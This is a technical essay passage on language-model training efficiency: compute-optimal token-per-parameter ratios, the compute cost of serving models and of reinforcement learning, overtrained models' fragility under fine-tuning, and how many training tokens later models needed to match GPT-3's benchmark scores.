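A model with more than 20 tokens per parameter is overtrained only if 20 was the best ratio for it. Meta estimated the best ratio for its flagship Llama 3 model instead of assuming it was 20. Its researchers trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOP and found the best size at each budget. They then extended this trend to the flagship's budget, nearly 4,000 times the largest they had tested, and got 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. By this standard, the 405-billion-parameter model they built was very slightly undertrained. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* calls the flagship's size approximately compute-optimal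 and adds that Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than was compute-optimal.

Part of the difference between 20 and 41 tokens per parameter comes from scale. In Meta's experiments, the best number of tokens grew as compute to the power 0.53, which implies an exponent of 0.47 for parameters and 0.06 for the ratio of tokens to parameters. The flagship was trained with 65 times Chinchilla's compute, which raises the best ratio by 28%. At Chinchilla's compute, Meta's trend would give a ratio of about 32, still well above 20. The remaining difference must come from the text, the model design or the way of measuring. The tokenizer is an unlikely cause, because Llama 3's tokens are fairly long, and longer tokens lower the best ratio.

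The corrected Chinchilla formula would have split the compute for Meta's flagship differently, with about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, but this would have had little effect on loss. Meta found that the curves of loss against model size grew flatter around their lowest point as compute increased, and chose 405 billion parameters partly for that reason. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, found that small models trained on 10, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter were also roughly compute-optimal, and suggested that the best ratio may be a range.

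Greater sparsity, meaning that each token uses a smaller share of the parameters, raises the optimal number of tokens per active parameter much further. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fits a version of the Chinchilla formula with added terms for sparsity. At every compute budget, greater sparsity raised the best number of total parameters, lowered the best number of active parameters and reduced the achievable loss. At the same training compute, halving the active parameters doubles the tokens and so quadruples the tokens per active parameter.

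DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a dense model with this compute, the corrected formula gives 177 billion parameters and 3.1 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 has 3.8 times as many total parameters but 4.8 times fewer active ones, and it was trained on 4.8 times as much text. Its ratio of tokens to active parameters is therefore about 23 times the dense optimum (4.8 squared). Some of this difference would be optimal for a sparse model even if no one ever used the model, and some may have been intended to make it cheaper to run, so comparing its 400 tokens per active parameter with the rule of thumb of 20 would wrongly treat the whole difference as overtraining.

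The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the capability. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that performance on memorization tasks kept improving as tokens per total parameter fell, but performance on reasoning tasks got worse past a certain number of parameters. A developer who cares mostly about mathematics may therefore prefer more tokens per parameter than one who cares mostly about factual recall.

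### Why serving costs favor small models

Hoffmann and colleagues minimized the loss for a given amount of training compute, which makes sense if training uses most of the compute. But a finished model also uses compute on every token it processes for users. Running a dense model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token. Training takes about 6N, because it involves both running the model and computing how to adjust each parameter, which takes roughly twice as many operations as running it.

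Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the two costs. If T is the total number of tokens that users send to the model and receive from it over its lifetime, then

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

They held the loss fixed, so that quality stayed the same, and looked for the N and D that minimized this sum. There is no general solution in closed form, so they solved it numerically. The condition for the minimum is still simple, though. Along a curve of equal loss, a smaller N requires a larger D, and lifetime compute is lowest where

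αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + T/(3D))

When T = 0, this is the compute-optimal condition from the previous section. As T grows, the size term must grow relative to the data term, which means fewer parameters and more text. Each served token counts a third as much as a training token.

Three models from the earlier table of ways to reach GPT-3's predicted loss show the effect. The figures are in units of 10²³ FLOP.

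| Model | Training only | With 4.5 trillion served tokens | With 36 trillion served tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens | 1.9 | 5.6 | 31.5 |
| 21 billion parameters, 2.0 trillion tokens | 2.4 | 4.3 | 17.2 |
| 13 billion parameters, 5.7 trillion tokens | 4.5 | 5.6 | 13.8 |

The 13-billion-parameter model takes 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP more to train than the 41-billion-parameter one but 5.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP less for each token served, so the two use equal total compute after about 4.5 trillion served tokens. A service handling ten billion tokens a day would reach that volume in about 15 months. At that volume, though, the 21-billion-parameter model uses about a quarter less total compute than either of the others. The 13-billion-parameter model becomes the size that uses the least total compute only at around 36 trillion served tokens.

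The break-even estimate is uncertain because it depends on the figure of 5.7 trillion training tokens, which has an error range of 3.3 to 11 trillion. Across that range, the break-even point would fall between 1.2 and 12 trillion served tokens.

Using the original Chinchilla constants, Sardana and colleagues calculated that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens, can save 17% of lifetime compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text. For a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion served tokens, they found that the best replacement has 13.6 billion parameters, 2.84 times as much training text and 28% lower lifetime compute. With the corrected constants, the best replacement would have about 11.6 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens, and would save about 43%. The saving is larger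 because the 30-billion-parameter model takes much less compute to train under the corrected constants, so serving accounts for more of its lifetime compute.

The calculation treats all operations as equally expensive, but chips often sit partly idle when a model generates text one token at a time. If an operation in serving cost twice as much as one in training, the 4.5 trillion would fall to about 2.3 trillion. The developer also has to guess the demand before training begins. Sardana and colleagues assume that demand depends only on quality, though they note that a smaller model may attract more use because it responds faster. They also assume that text is plentiful, so using more of it requires only more compute.

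In a mixture-of-experts model, active parameters replace N in both the training and serving terms, so this design reduces compute for both. It doesn't reduce memory in the same way, since all the experts must be stored. This helps explain how DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 can have so many total parameters and still take fairly little compute to run.

Erdil counts the surge in demand after GPT-4 among the main reasons frontier models shrank. His others include the change from the 2020 scaling rule to Chinchilla's, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. He also points to models that reason at length before they answer. If a model generates ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees, it generates eleven times as many tokens for an answer of the same length. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing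 much faster than supply.

Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, partly because the switch to Chinchilla's rule could happen only once. Some open models have grown since then. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 32 billion active parameters. The *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion for its successor, out of 2.8 trillion in total. To match K2's ratio of training tokens to parameters, K3 would need 43 trillion tokens counting total parameters or 50 trillion counting active ones, and both figures are higher than for any model in the first table.

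### Text generated for reinforcement learning

Some of the text a model generates never reaches a user. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating an attempt takes 2N operations per token, the same as serving, and training on it takes about 6N more. If the developer trains on everything the model generates, each token takes about 8N operations, four times as many as a served token.

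For R tokens of this kind, the lifetime compute becomes 6ND + 2NT + 8NR, and the last factor in the condition for the minimum becomes 1 + (T + 4R)/(3D). The 13-billion-parameter model would then break even with the 41-billion-parameter one after about 1.1 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, before serving any users. If the developer discards most attempts without training on them, the break-even point rises toward 4.5 trillion tokens.

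This assumes that both models need the same number of attempts, which equal loss after pretraining doesn't guarantee. If the small model succeeded less often, it would need more attempts, which would reduce its advantage.

### Does the loss keep falling as predicted?

The case for overtraining depends on small models continuing to learn far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three web collections with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They assumed that the two exponents in the Chinchilla formula were equal and rewrote it in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

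L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η)

Here a, b and η are constants fitted to the data, and a is not the exponent from the previous section. The ratio M appears only in the brackets, so overtraining increases the avoidable loss by a constant factor but doesn't change how fast it falls as compute grows. On a logarithmic plot of avoidable loss against compute, models with different ratios should therefore lie on parallel lines, and they roughly did.

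The team then fitted the formula to five small runs, four with 20 tokens per parameter and one with 320. They used the fit to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss, although the large run took 300 times as much compute as all five small ones together. They also used a larger set of runs to predict the model's average error on 17 benchmarks to within 3.6%.

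Errors on individual benchmarks were much harder to predict than the average error. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on one of the collections, the prediction was off by only 0.05% for the average error but by 26% for the error on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On another collection, the HellaSwag prediction was off by 80%.

Even a 0.7% error in the loss can matter to an estimate of how much text a model needs. At a loss of 2.0, the error is 0.014, which is larger than the 0.01 difference that produced the range of 3.3 to 11 trillion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model.

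Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest size on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter and the others on at most 1,000. Loss was still falling and benchmark scores were still rising at the end of the longest runs. However, formulas fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated the benefit of additional text at extreme ratios, and no version of the formula fitted the smallest size's longest runs well.

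*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that a formula meant to predict overtrained models must be fitted to some overtrained runs. Gadre and colleagues had included one, which may partly explain why their prediction held up. The estimate in the 13-billion-parameter row lacks that support. It is for 439 tokens per parameter, but the formula was fitted to the Chinchilla runs, which mostly used fewer than about 100. If the formula underestimates the loss at that ratio, the model would need more than 5.7 trillion training tokens, and it would break even only after more than 4.5 trillion served tokens.

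### Overtrained models can be harder to fine-tune

A model with a lower loss after pretraining doesn't always keep that advantage after further training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, saved at different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each one (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to follow instructions.

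Before fine-tuning, the versions of OLMo-1B trained on more text were always better. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks such as ARC. Overall, it dropped to the level of the version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. This effect, called catastrophic overtraining, appeared in OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,500 per parameter, but not in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

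In experiments on models of 15 to 90 million parameters, trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, adding random noise of a fixed size to the parameters did steadily more damage as pretraining got longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. More pretraining therefore makes a model better but also more easily damaged by changes to its parameters, and past some point the damage outweighs the improvement. Smaller changes postpone that point but limit how much the model can learn from the fine-tuning examples.

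Most models in the first table were trained on fewer than 2,500 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to get worse. Llama 3 8B, at 1,875, is below that ratio but far above the roughly 430 that Springer and colleagues tested in models of about its size. Qwen3-30B-A3B is below 2,500 if all its parameters are counted and far above it if only active ones are, and experiments on dense models can't show which count is relevant.

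Two later studies suggest that the number of tokens isn't the whole cause. In one, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models at a range of learning rates. Among versions that fitted the new examples equally well, those fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their earlier abilities. They trace the fragility to the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining, which lets the model settle where the loss is "sharper", meaning it rises steeply when the parameters change. Springer and colleagues had lowered the rate to zero in all their small models and still saw fragility grow with more text. The two findings are compatible, since a longer run also spends more steps at low rates.

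In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent the problem during pretraining, using a method that looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if they are changed slightly. In a model with 60 million parameters trained on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1, compared with 0.5 after ordinary training. The method's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text, which also confirms that models become more fragile the longer they are trained in the ordinary way.

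The method roughly doubles the computation needed for each training step, but developers may need it only near the end of training. Watts and colleagues took a version of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the method on another 50 billion. The resulting model lost 31% less of its earlier ability than one trained with the standard recipe when both were fine-tuned on mathematics, and 40% less when their parameters were compressed to four bits each. In the small models, a simpler change also helped: lowering the learning rate only over the last 5% of training gave the best results after fine-tuning, even though lowering it over the last 20% gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning.

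## How many tokens did later models use to match GPT-3?

GPT-3's published benchmark scores can serve as a fixed target for later models. Brown and colleagues reported most of these scores in three settings: with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Later developers repeated only some of the tests, so whether a model "matches GPT-3" depends on which ones they chose.

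### LLaMA-13B against GPT-3

In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. That was 3.3 times as many tokens as GPT-3, but the training used 7.8 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*).

LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of seven zero-shot tests of common sense, reading and school science. It led by 17.6 percentage points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) but only 0.3 on HellaSwag, and it trailed by about a point on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and OpenBookQA (elementary science). It also scored 46.9% on MMLU, the set of exam questions, against GPT-3's 43.9%, and did slightly better on reading comprehension exams. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, may be an exception. GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot and LLaMA-13B scored 56.6%, but the two teams used different selections of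 questions.

Part of this result reflects the usual trade-off between model size and amount of training text, which the corrected Chinchilla formula can estimate. It predicts a loss of 2.05 for a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens. A model of GPT-3's size would reach that loss after about 150 billion tokens, fewer than GPT-3 was trained on. With the same training recipe and text as GPT-3, LLaMA-13B should therefore have done worse. It scored higher on most tests, so something else must have improved, such as the text, the model design or the fit between the text and the tests.

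### Other models at or near GPT-3's level

*GLaM* (2021) describes a mixture-of-experts model from Google, which the table shows partway through training. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) presents Microsoft's phi-1.5, which was trained mostly on text generated by other models. The DCLM model comes from *DataComp-LM*, and the BETR model, named after a method that selects web pages resembling benchmark questions, comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Epoch AI lists the token counts and compute for Llama 2 7B.

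| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens seen | Unique tokens | Compute (GPT-3 = 1) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | about 240 billion | 1 | 43.9% |
| GLaM, partway | Dec 2021 | 1.2 trillion (96.6 billion active) | 280 billion | not given | 0.5 | not given |
| LLaMA-13B | Feb 2023 | 13 billion | 1 trillion | about 960 billion | 0.25 | 46.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | Jul 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.27 | 45.3% |
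| phi-1.5 | Sep 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | 30 billion | 0.004 | 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 15 trillion | 2.3 | 66% |
| DCLM 7B | Jun 2024 | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | at most 276 billion | 0.04 | 50.8% |
| BETR 7B | Jul 2025 | 7 billion | 140 billion | at most 140 billion | 0.02 | 48.9% |

The five models that beat GPT-3 on MMLU were trained on between 140 billion and 15 trillion tokens, a hundredfold range. Two of them, DCLM 7B and BETR 7B, used fewer tokens than GPT-3.

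GLaM matched GPT-3 with slightly fewer tokens in 2021. Google tested it on 29 of the datasets that Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3, and grouped the results into six combinations of task type and number of examples. After 280 billion tokens, GLaM was well ahead of GPT-3 in four combinations and level with it in another. But GLaM had almost seven times as many parameters in total, and larger models generally need less text for the same result. Its tokenizer also had a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, and large vocabularies tend to make each token longer, so GLaM may not have been trained on less text than GPT-3.

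### When did these models pass GPT-3?

Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, more than the model needed to match GPT-3. It finished 22 points ahead on MMLU and could have drawn level at any earlier point in the run. Developers had no reason to stop training at GPT-3's level, since they were competing with current models and wanted small ones that were cheap to run. Touvron and colleagues found that even their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after 1 trillion tokens.

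The number of training tokens can be a poor guide to a model's score. *EvoLM* (2025) reports that its models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 320 billion tokens, did as well as or slightly better than TinyLlama-1B, trained on 2 trillion, and Qwen1.5-4B, trained on 3 trillion. The training text also differed, so the six- and ninefold gaps in token count reflect both better text and extra tokens that added little.

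In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a version of OLMo-2-1B trained on 210 billion tokens reached 94% of the benchmark performance of the official release, which was trained on 4 trillion. The last few points may have taken most of the remaining tokens, so the result doesn't show that the release needed only a nineteenth of its text. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) reports a more extreme ratio, 87% of SmolLM-135M's average score with 2% of its tokens, but cautions against treating it as a measure of efficiency. Scores don't rise in proportion to tokens, and both models can earn part of their scores on multiple-choice tests by guessing.

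Scores from partway through training are better evidence of when a model passed the target. LLaMA-13B's scores rose fairly steadily on most tests, and it finished only 0.3 points above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, so it probably passed GPT-3 there near the end of its trillion tokens. It finished far ahead on BoolQ, so it probably passed GPT-3 much earlier on that test. A score from midway through a long run can understate what a model could reach with that many tokens, because the learning rate hasn't yet come down.

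The DCLM models avoid this problem because each was a complete training run. The 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 38.3% on MMLU when trained on 138 billion tokens and 50.8% when trained on 276 billion. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the tokens, it would reach GPT-3's 43.9% at about 190 billion. That is a little under two thirds of GPT-3's token count, in a model with one twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters and using about one fortieth of its training compute.

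However, MMLU may be an unusually easy test on which to match GPT-3. Gopher, which had as many training tokens as GPT-3 and 1.6 times the parameters, scored 60.0% on MMLU, but the two models scored nearly the same on several other tests. Touvron and colleagues suggest that Gopher did better on MMLU because it was trained on many more books.

### The phi models and their hidden data

Phi-1.5 seems to offer the largest saving in the table, but it only partly matched GPT-3. Microsoft trained it on five passes over 30 billion tokens, using about 1/270 of GPT-3's compute. It beat GPT-3's published scores on BoolQ, WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and ARC-Easy (simpler science questions), but was 6 points behind on MMLU and 4 on PIQA.

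Most of phi-1.5's training text came from other language models. The team started with the data for phi-1, a programming model described in *Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That data was 6 billion tokens of filtered code and related web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The team added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics and put samples of web text in the prompts to make the synthetic text more varied.

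When a model trains on text written by a stronger "teacher" model, its token count leaves out the tokens the teacher was trained on. The teacher's text can explain a fact clearly once, while a model trained on the web might have to learn it from many passing mentions. phi-1.5's teacher, GPT-3.5, is a successor to GPT-3, so phi-1.5's 30 billion tokens don't show that 30 billion would have been enough in 2020, when no such teacher existed.

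Adding all of the teacher's training text to the student's count would overstate the total, because a student learns only part of its teacher's knowledge and one teacher can generate text for many students. Thirty billion tokens is a fair count of the text needed by a developer who already has access to a teacher, but it is much too low as a count of the human writing behind the capability.

The team also trained a model of the same size on filtered web pages and code, with no synthetic text. It scored 60.4% on WinoGrande and 30.9% on MMLU, compared with 73.4% and 37.6% for phi-1.5. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, it scored below 3%, while phi-1.5 reached 40.2% by writing short programs. The model without synthetic text beat GPT-3 on only one of the three tests where phi-1.5 had done so, BoolQ. Much of the apparent reduction in training tokens therefore came from the synthetic text.

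### Are the scores comparable?

Different teams can report very different scores for the same model. Meta reported 76.1% on HellaSwag for LLaMA-7B, while Microsoft reported 56.2% when comparing it with phi-1.5. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder science questions, Meta reported 47.6% and Microsoft 38.5%. Phi-1.5 scored 44.4% on that test and GPT-3 scored 51.4%, but if Meta's method raised phi-1.5's score as much as it raised LLaMA-7B's, phi-1.5 would be slightly ahead. With the same adjustment on HellaSwag, it would still be well behind. The two teams nearly agree on LLaMA-7B's PIQA and MMLU scores, so the evidence that phi-1.5 trails GPT-3 on those tests is more reliable.

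Such differences come partly from how teams use a model's probabilities to choose between answers. A longer answer is usually less probable because it has more words, so teams adjust for length. On most tests, Brown and colleagues adjusted for the number of tokens, and Touvron and colleagues for the number of characters. On ARC, Brown and colleagues instead divided each answer's probability by its probability without the question. GPT-3's low BoolQ score of 60.5% may also be partly due to the test setup, since Gopher got 79.3% with the same number of training tokens. LLaMA-13B's largest lead over GPT-3, on BoolQ, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

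How a question is asked can also change when in training a model appears to gain an ability. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) compares two ways of testing analogies on versions of OLMo 7B saved during training. The model improved earlier when it only had to choose between answers than when it had to produce one.

Contamination, where test questions leak into the training text, can inflate the scores of either GPT-3 or later models. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues judged the effect small on most tests. Published tests and discussions of them had more opportunity to enter the training text of later models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compares models' scores on GSM8K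 and a new set of similar problems. Many models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while models released before GSM8K did about equally well on both.

Training aimed at the tests probably matters more. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) examined 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 200 million tokens of mathematics for GSM8K. The older models gained much more from this fine-tuning, which eliminated the newer models' lead.

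GPT-3 was too large to be in this comparison, but the result suggests that its 43.9% score partly reflects unfamiliarity with the question format. A little practice with the format might have considerably raised the score that later models had to match. Newer models had no clear lead on ARC and HellaSwag at equal compute until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

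In the BETR experiments, the choice of training text alone changed scores substantially. Every model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on 140 billion tokens. A model trained on pages selected to resemble MMLU's practice questions scored 53.0% on MMLU, well above GPT-3's score. A model trained on pages selected to resemble LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, scored 26.2% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The MMLU-targeted model scored only 25.3% on TriviaQA, compared with 48.8% for a model trained on pages selected to resemble TriviaQA.

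The BETR 7B model in the table was trained on pages selected for ten benchmarks together. It also beat GPT-3's published scores on PIQA, WinoGrande and ARC-Easy, but not on ARC-Challenge or LAMBADA. With ten times as many training tokens, text selected for those ten benchmarks gave the best average on them but only the third-best average on 39 others. The 140 billion tokens were enough for the model to match GPT-3 on some of the benchmarks its training pages were selected for, which is a weaker result than matching GPT-3's general ability.

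### The estimate of a 170-fold compute saving

According to an informal estimate posted online in 2024, matching GPT-3's performance took about 170 times less compute than it had in 2020. The estimate multiplies assumed savings from better model designs, mixture-of-experts layers, unpublished methods, Chinchilla's split between parameters and tokens, and better training text. It assumes that better text reduces compute by a factor of 1 to 6, with a central value of about 2.4, mostly through stricter filtering of web pages. It excludes text written by GPT-4, because training on a stronger model's output would make the comparison with GPT-3 unfair.

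The estimate doesn't include a token count, but one can be calculated by assuming a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, 1/170 of GPT-3's compute would train a model with about 4 billion parameters on 79 billion tokens. The estimate includes a threefold saving from Chinchilla's split, but the corrected formula gives a 1.6-fold saving for GPT-3. Using the 1.6-fold figure reduces the total saving to about 90-fold and raises the token count to about 110 billion.

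DCLM 7B is estimated to have matched GPT-3 on MMLU after 190 billion tokens, with about a fortieth of GPT-3's training compute. It used no mixture-of-experts layers or unpublished methods. In the estimate that multiplies separate savings, the other three factors give a saving of only about 20-fold, or 11-fold with the corrected Chinchilla figure. Either better text saves more compute than that estimate assumed, or MMLU exaggerates the progress. The fine-tuning results suggest that MMLU's exaggeration explains at least part of the gap.

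## How many tokens do newer recipes and datasets save in controlled experiments?

The models that matched GPT-3 differed from it in size, design, training text and tuning, so we can't tell from their token counts which change saved tokens. A controlled experiment changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. Researchers have mostly varied either the corpus (the training text) or the recipe (how a model is built and trained, apart from its size and text).

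### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

The widest experiment of this kind comes from a September 2026 essay on whether pretraining progress came mostly from data or from models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one published recipe and one public corpus to represent what was openly known. The recipes run from GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3, to OLMo 2, an open model from 2025. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from far larger web scrapes.

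The researchers trained models at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and the same batch size. They tuned the learning rate for each recipe at five combinations of model size and training length, except for OLMo 2, whose developers had published suitable settings. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

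Each gain is the older version's compute budget divided by the smallest budget at which the newer version reached the same score. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 corpus to the 2025 corpus cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and changing the recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7.

The year-by-year steps are less reliable than these totals. The recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from the early 2020s, scored worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, even though it had a lower loss on held-out text. Hyperparameters also matter a great deal at this scale, and because the researchers could do only limited tuning, they think the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than their error bars. They left out improvements to tokenizers and didn't test synthetic text.

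### Why the combined gain is 15-fold and not 44-fold

The researchers also compared the 2019 recipe and corpus directly with those of 2025, and found a joint saving of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is a third of the 44-fold saving implied by multiplying 12.0 by 3.7.

The new corpus and the new recipe each save fewer tokens once the other is in place, so multiplying their separate savings overstates the total. The second saving has to be measured with the first upgrade already applied. If the new corpus alone saves 12-fold, adding the new recipe saves only about another 1.25-fold, for a total of 15-fold. If the new recipe comes first and saves 3.7-fold, adding the new corpus saves about another fourfold.

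This seems to conflict with another of the essay's results. The researchers trained all 49 pairings of recipe and corpus at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and a sum of one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variation in scores. They concluded that the two kinds of progress are mostly independent. However, score gains can add up without the compute savings multiplying, because a three-point gain saves much less compute when scores climb steeply with compute than when they climb slowly. If the score gains added exactly, the 2025 pairing's scores would only have to climb 40% more steeply than those of the single upgrades for the saving to be 15-fold instead of 44-fold.

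Noise may also explain part of the gap. The one-standard-deviation range for the joint rate is 1.49- to 1.65-fold a year, or 11- to 20-fold in total. If the errors in the three rates are independent, the difference between 15-fold and 44-fold is about 2.4 standard deviations, which would rarely occur by chance. However, the error bars don't include the uncertainty from limited tuning. The direct comparison is the better measure of total progress because it requires no assumption about how the gains combine.

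### From compute saved to tokens saved

The essay gives its gains in compute, so finding the saving in tokens takes a further step. Since C is roughly 6ND, a model trained on r tokens per parameter uses

D = √(rC/6)

If r stays the same, the number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a 15-fold reduction in compute means about 3.9 times fewer tokens. The range of 11- to 20-fold reductions in compute corresponds to 3.3 to 4.5 times fewer tokens. Over six years, a 3.9-fold reduction means the number of tokens needed for a fixed score fell by about 20% a year.

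This saving is derived rather than measured, and it assumes that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for both pairings and at both budgets. The saving would be 5.5-fold if the 2025 pairing's best ratio were half that of the 2019 pairing, as DeepSeek's finding about better text might suggest, and 2.7-fold if it were double. The ratio would have to rise 15-fold to cancel the saving. The exact exponent matters less, since the saving is 3.7-fold with the corrected Chinchilla value and 4.2-fold with Meta's value for Llama 3.

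At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens. With the 2025 recipe and corpus, a model with about 75 million parameters would get the same score after training on 1.5 billion tokens. A 290-million-parameter model trained the new way would need even fewer tokens, because larger models need less text to reach the same result. If the corrected Chinchilla exponents apply to the 2025 recipe and corpus, it would need about 0.6 billion.

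| Upgrade from 2019 to 2025 | Compute saving (measured) | Token saving with the model resized (derived) | Token saving with the model size kept (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Corpus only | 12.0 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Both | about 15 | 3.9 | 9.6 |

Under the strictest reading of the question, a fixed rule sets the model size, so the relevant token savings are those measured with the model resized. Many published claims hold model size constant, which makes the same improvement look two to three times as large.

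### Changing only the text

FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb, a web collection of about 15 trillion tokens that had already been filtered once. Its developers used a classifier to rate each page for educational value and kept about 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the collection.

Andrej Karpathy trained copies of GPT-2 on this text, and Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses these runs to estimate how many tokens the better corpus saved. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was probably trained on about 100 billion tokens. Karpathy's copy matched its HellaSwag score with fewer than 30 billion, and his copy of the smallest GPT-2 matched the original's score with fewer than 10 billion. That would make the savings at least threefold for the largest model and tenfold for the smallest.

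Both figures overstate the value of the newer text. GPT-2's original corpus held only about 10 billion tokens, so training on 100 billion took roughly ten passes, while Karpathy's models were trained on each page once. If a repeated token was half as useful as a fresh one on average, which is high for ten passes by Chai and Xiong's estimates, GPT-2's 100 billion tokens were equivalent to about 55 billion fresh ones, and the saving for the large model falls to about twofold. Karpathy's copy of the large model used up to three times more unique tokens than the original.

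The smallest GPT-2 was also heavily overtrained. If it too was trained on 100 billion tokens, it had about 800 per parameter. At that ratio, more text brings little improvement, so a slightly better corpus could replace a very large number of tokens. Gundlach suspects that better text quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, saved about two- to fourfold. The 3.5-fold saving derived from the yearly corpora falls in that range, although it comes from different tests.

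DataComp-LM was designed to isolate the effect of training text by fixing the model and training procedure at each of several scales. Participants change only how they select text from a shared pool. The standard corpus leaves out 98% of the pool, much of it duplicates. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 64% on MMLU after 2.6 trillion training tokens, while Llama 3 8B scored 66% after 15 trillion, nearly six times as many.

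That last comparison is weaker than the testbed's own experiments, because Meta used a different recipe and a mix of text meant to cover many languages and code. Llama 3 8B may also have reached 64% on MMLU long before the end of its training run. MMLU scores depend heavily on the choice of training text, as the BETR models showed. Educational prose may likewise prepare models unusually well for the tests that researchers use to judge FineWeb-Edu.

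### Changing only the method

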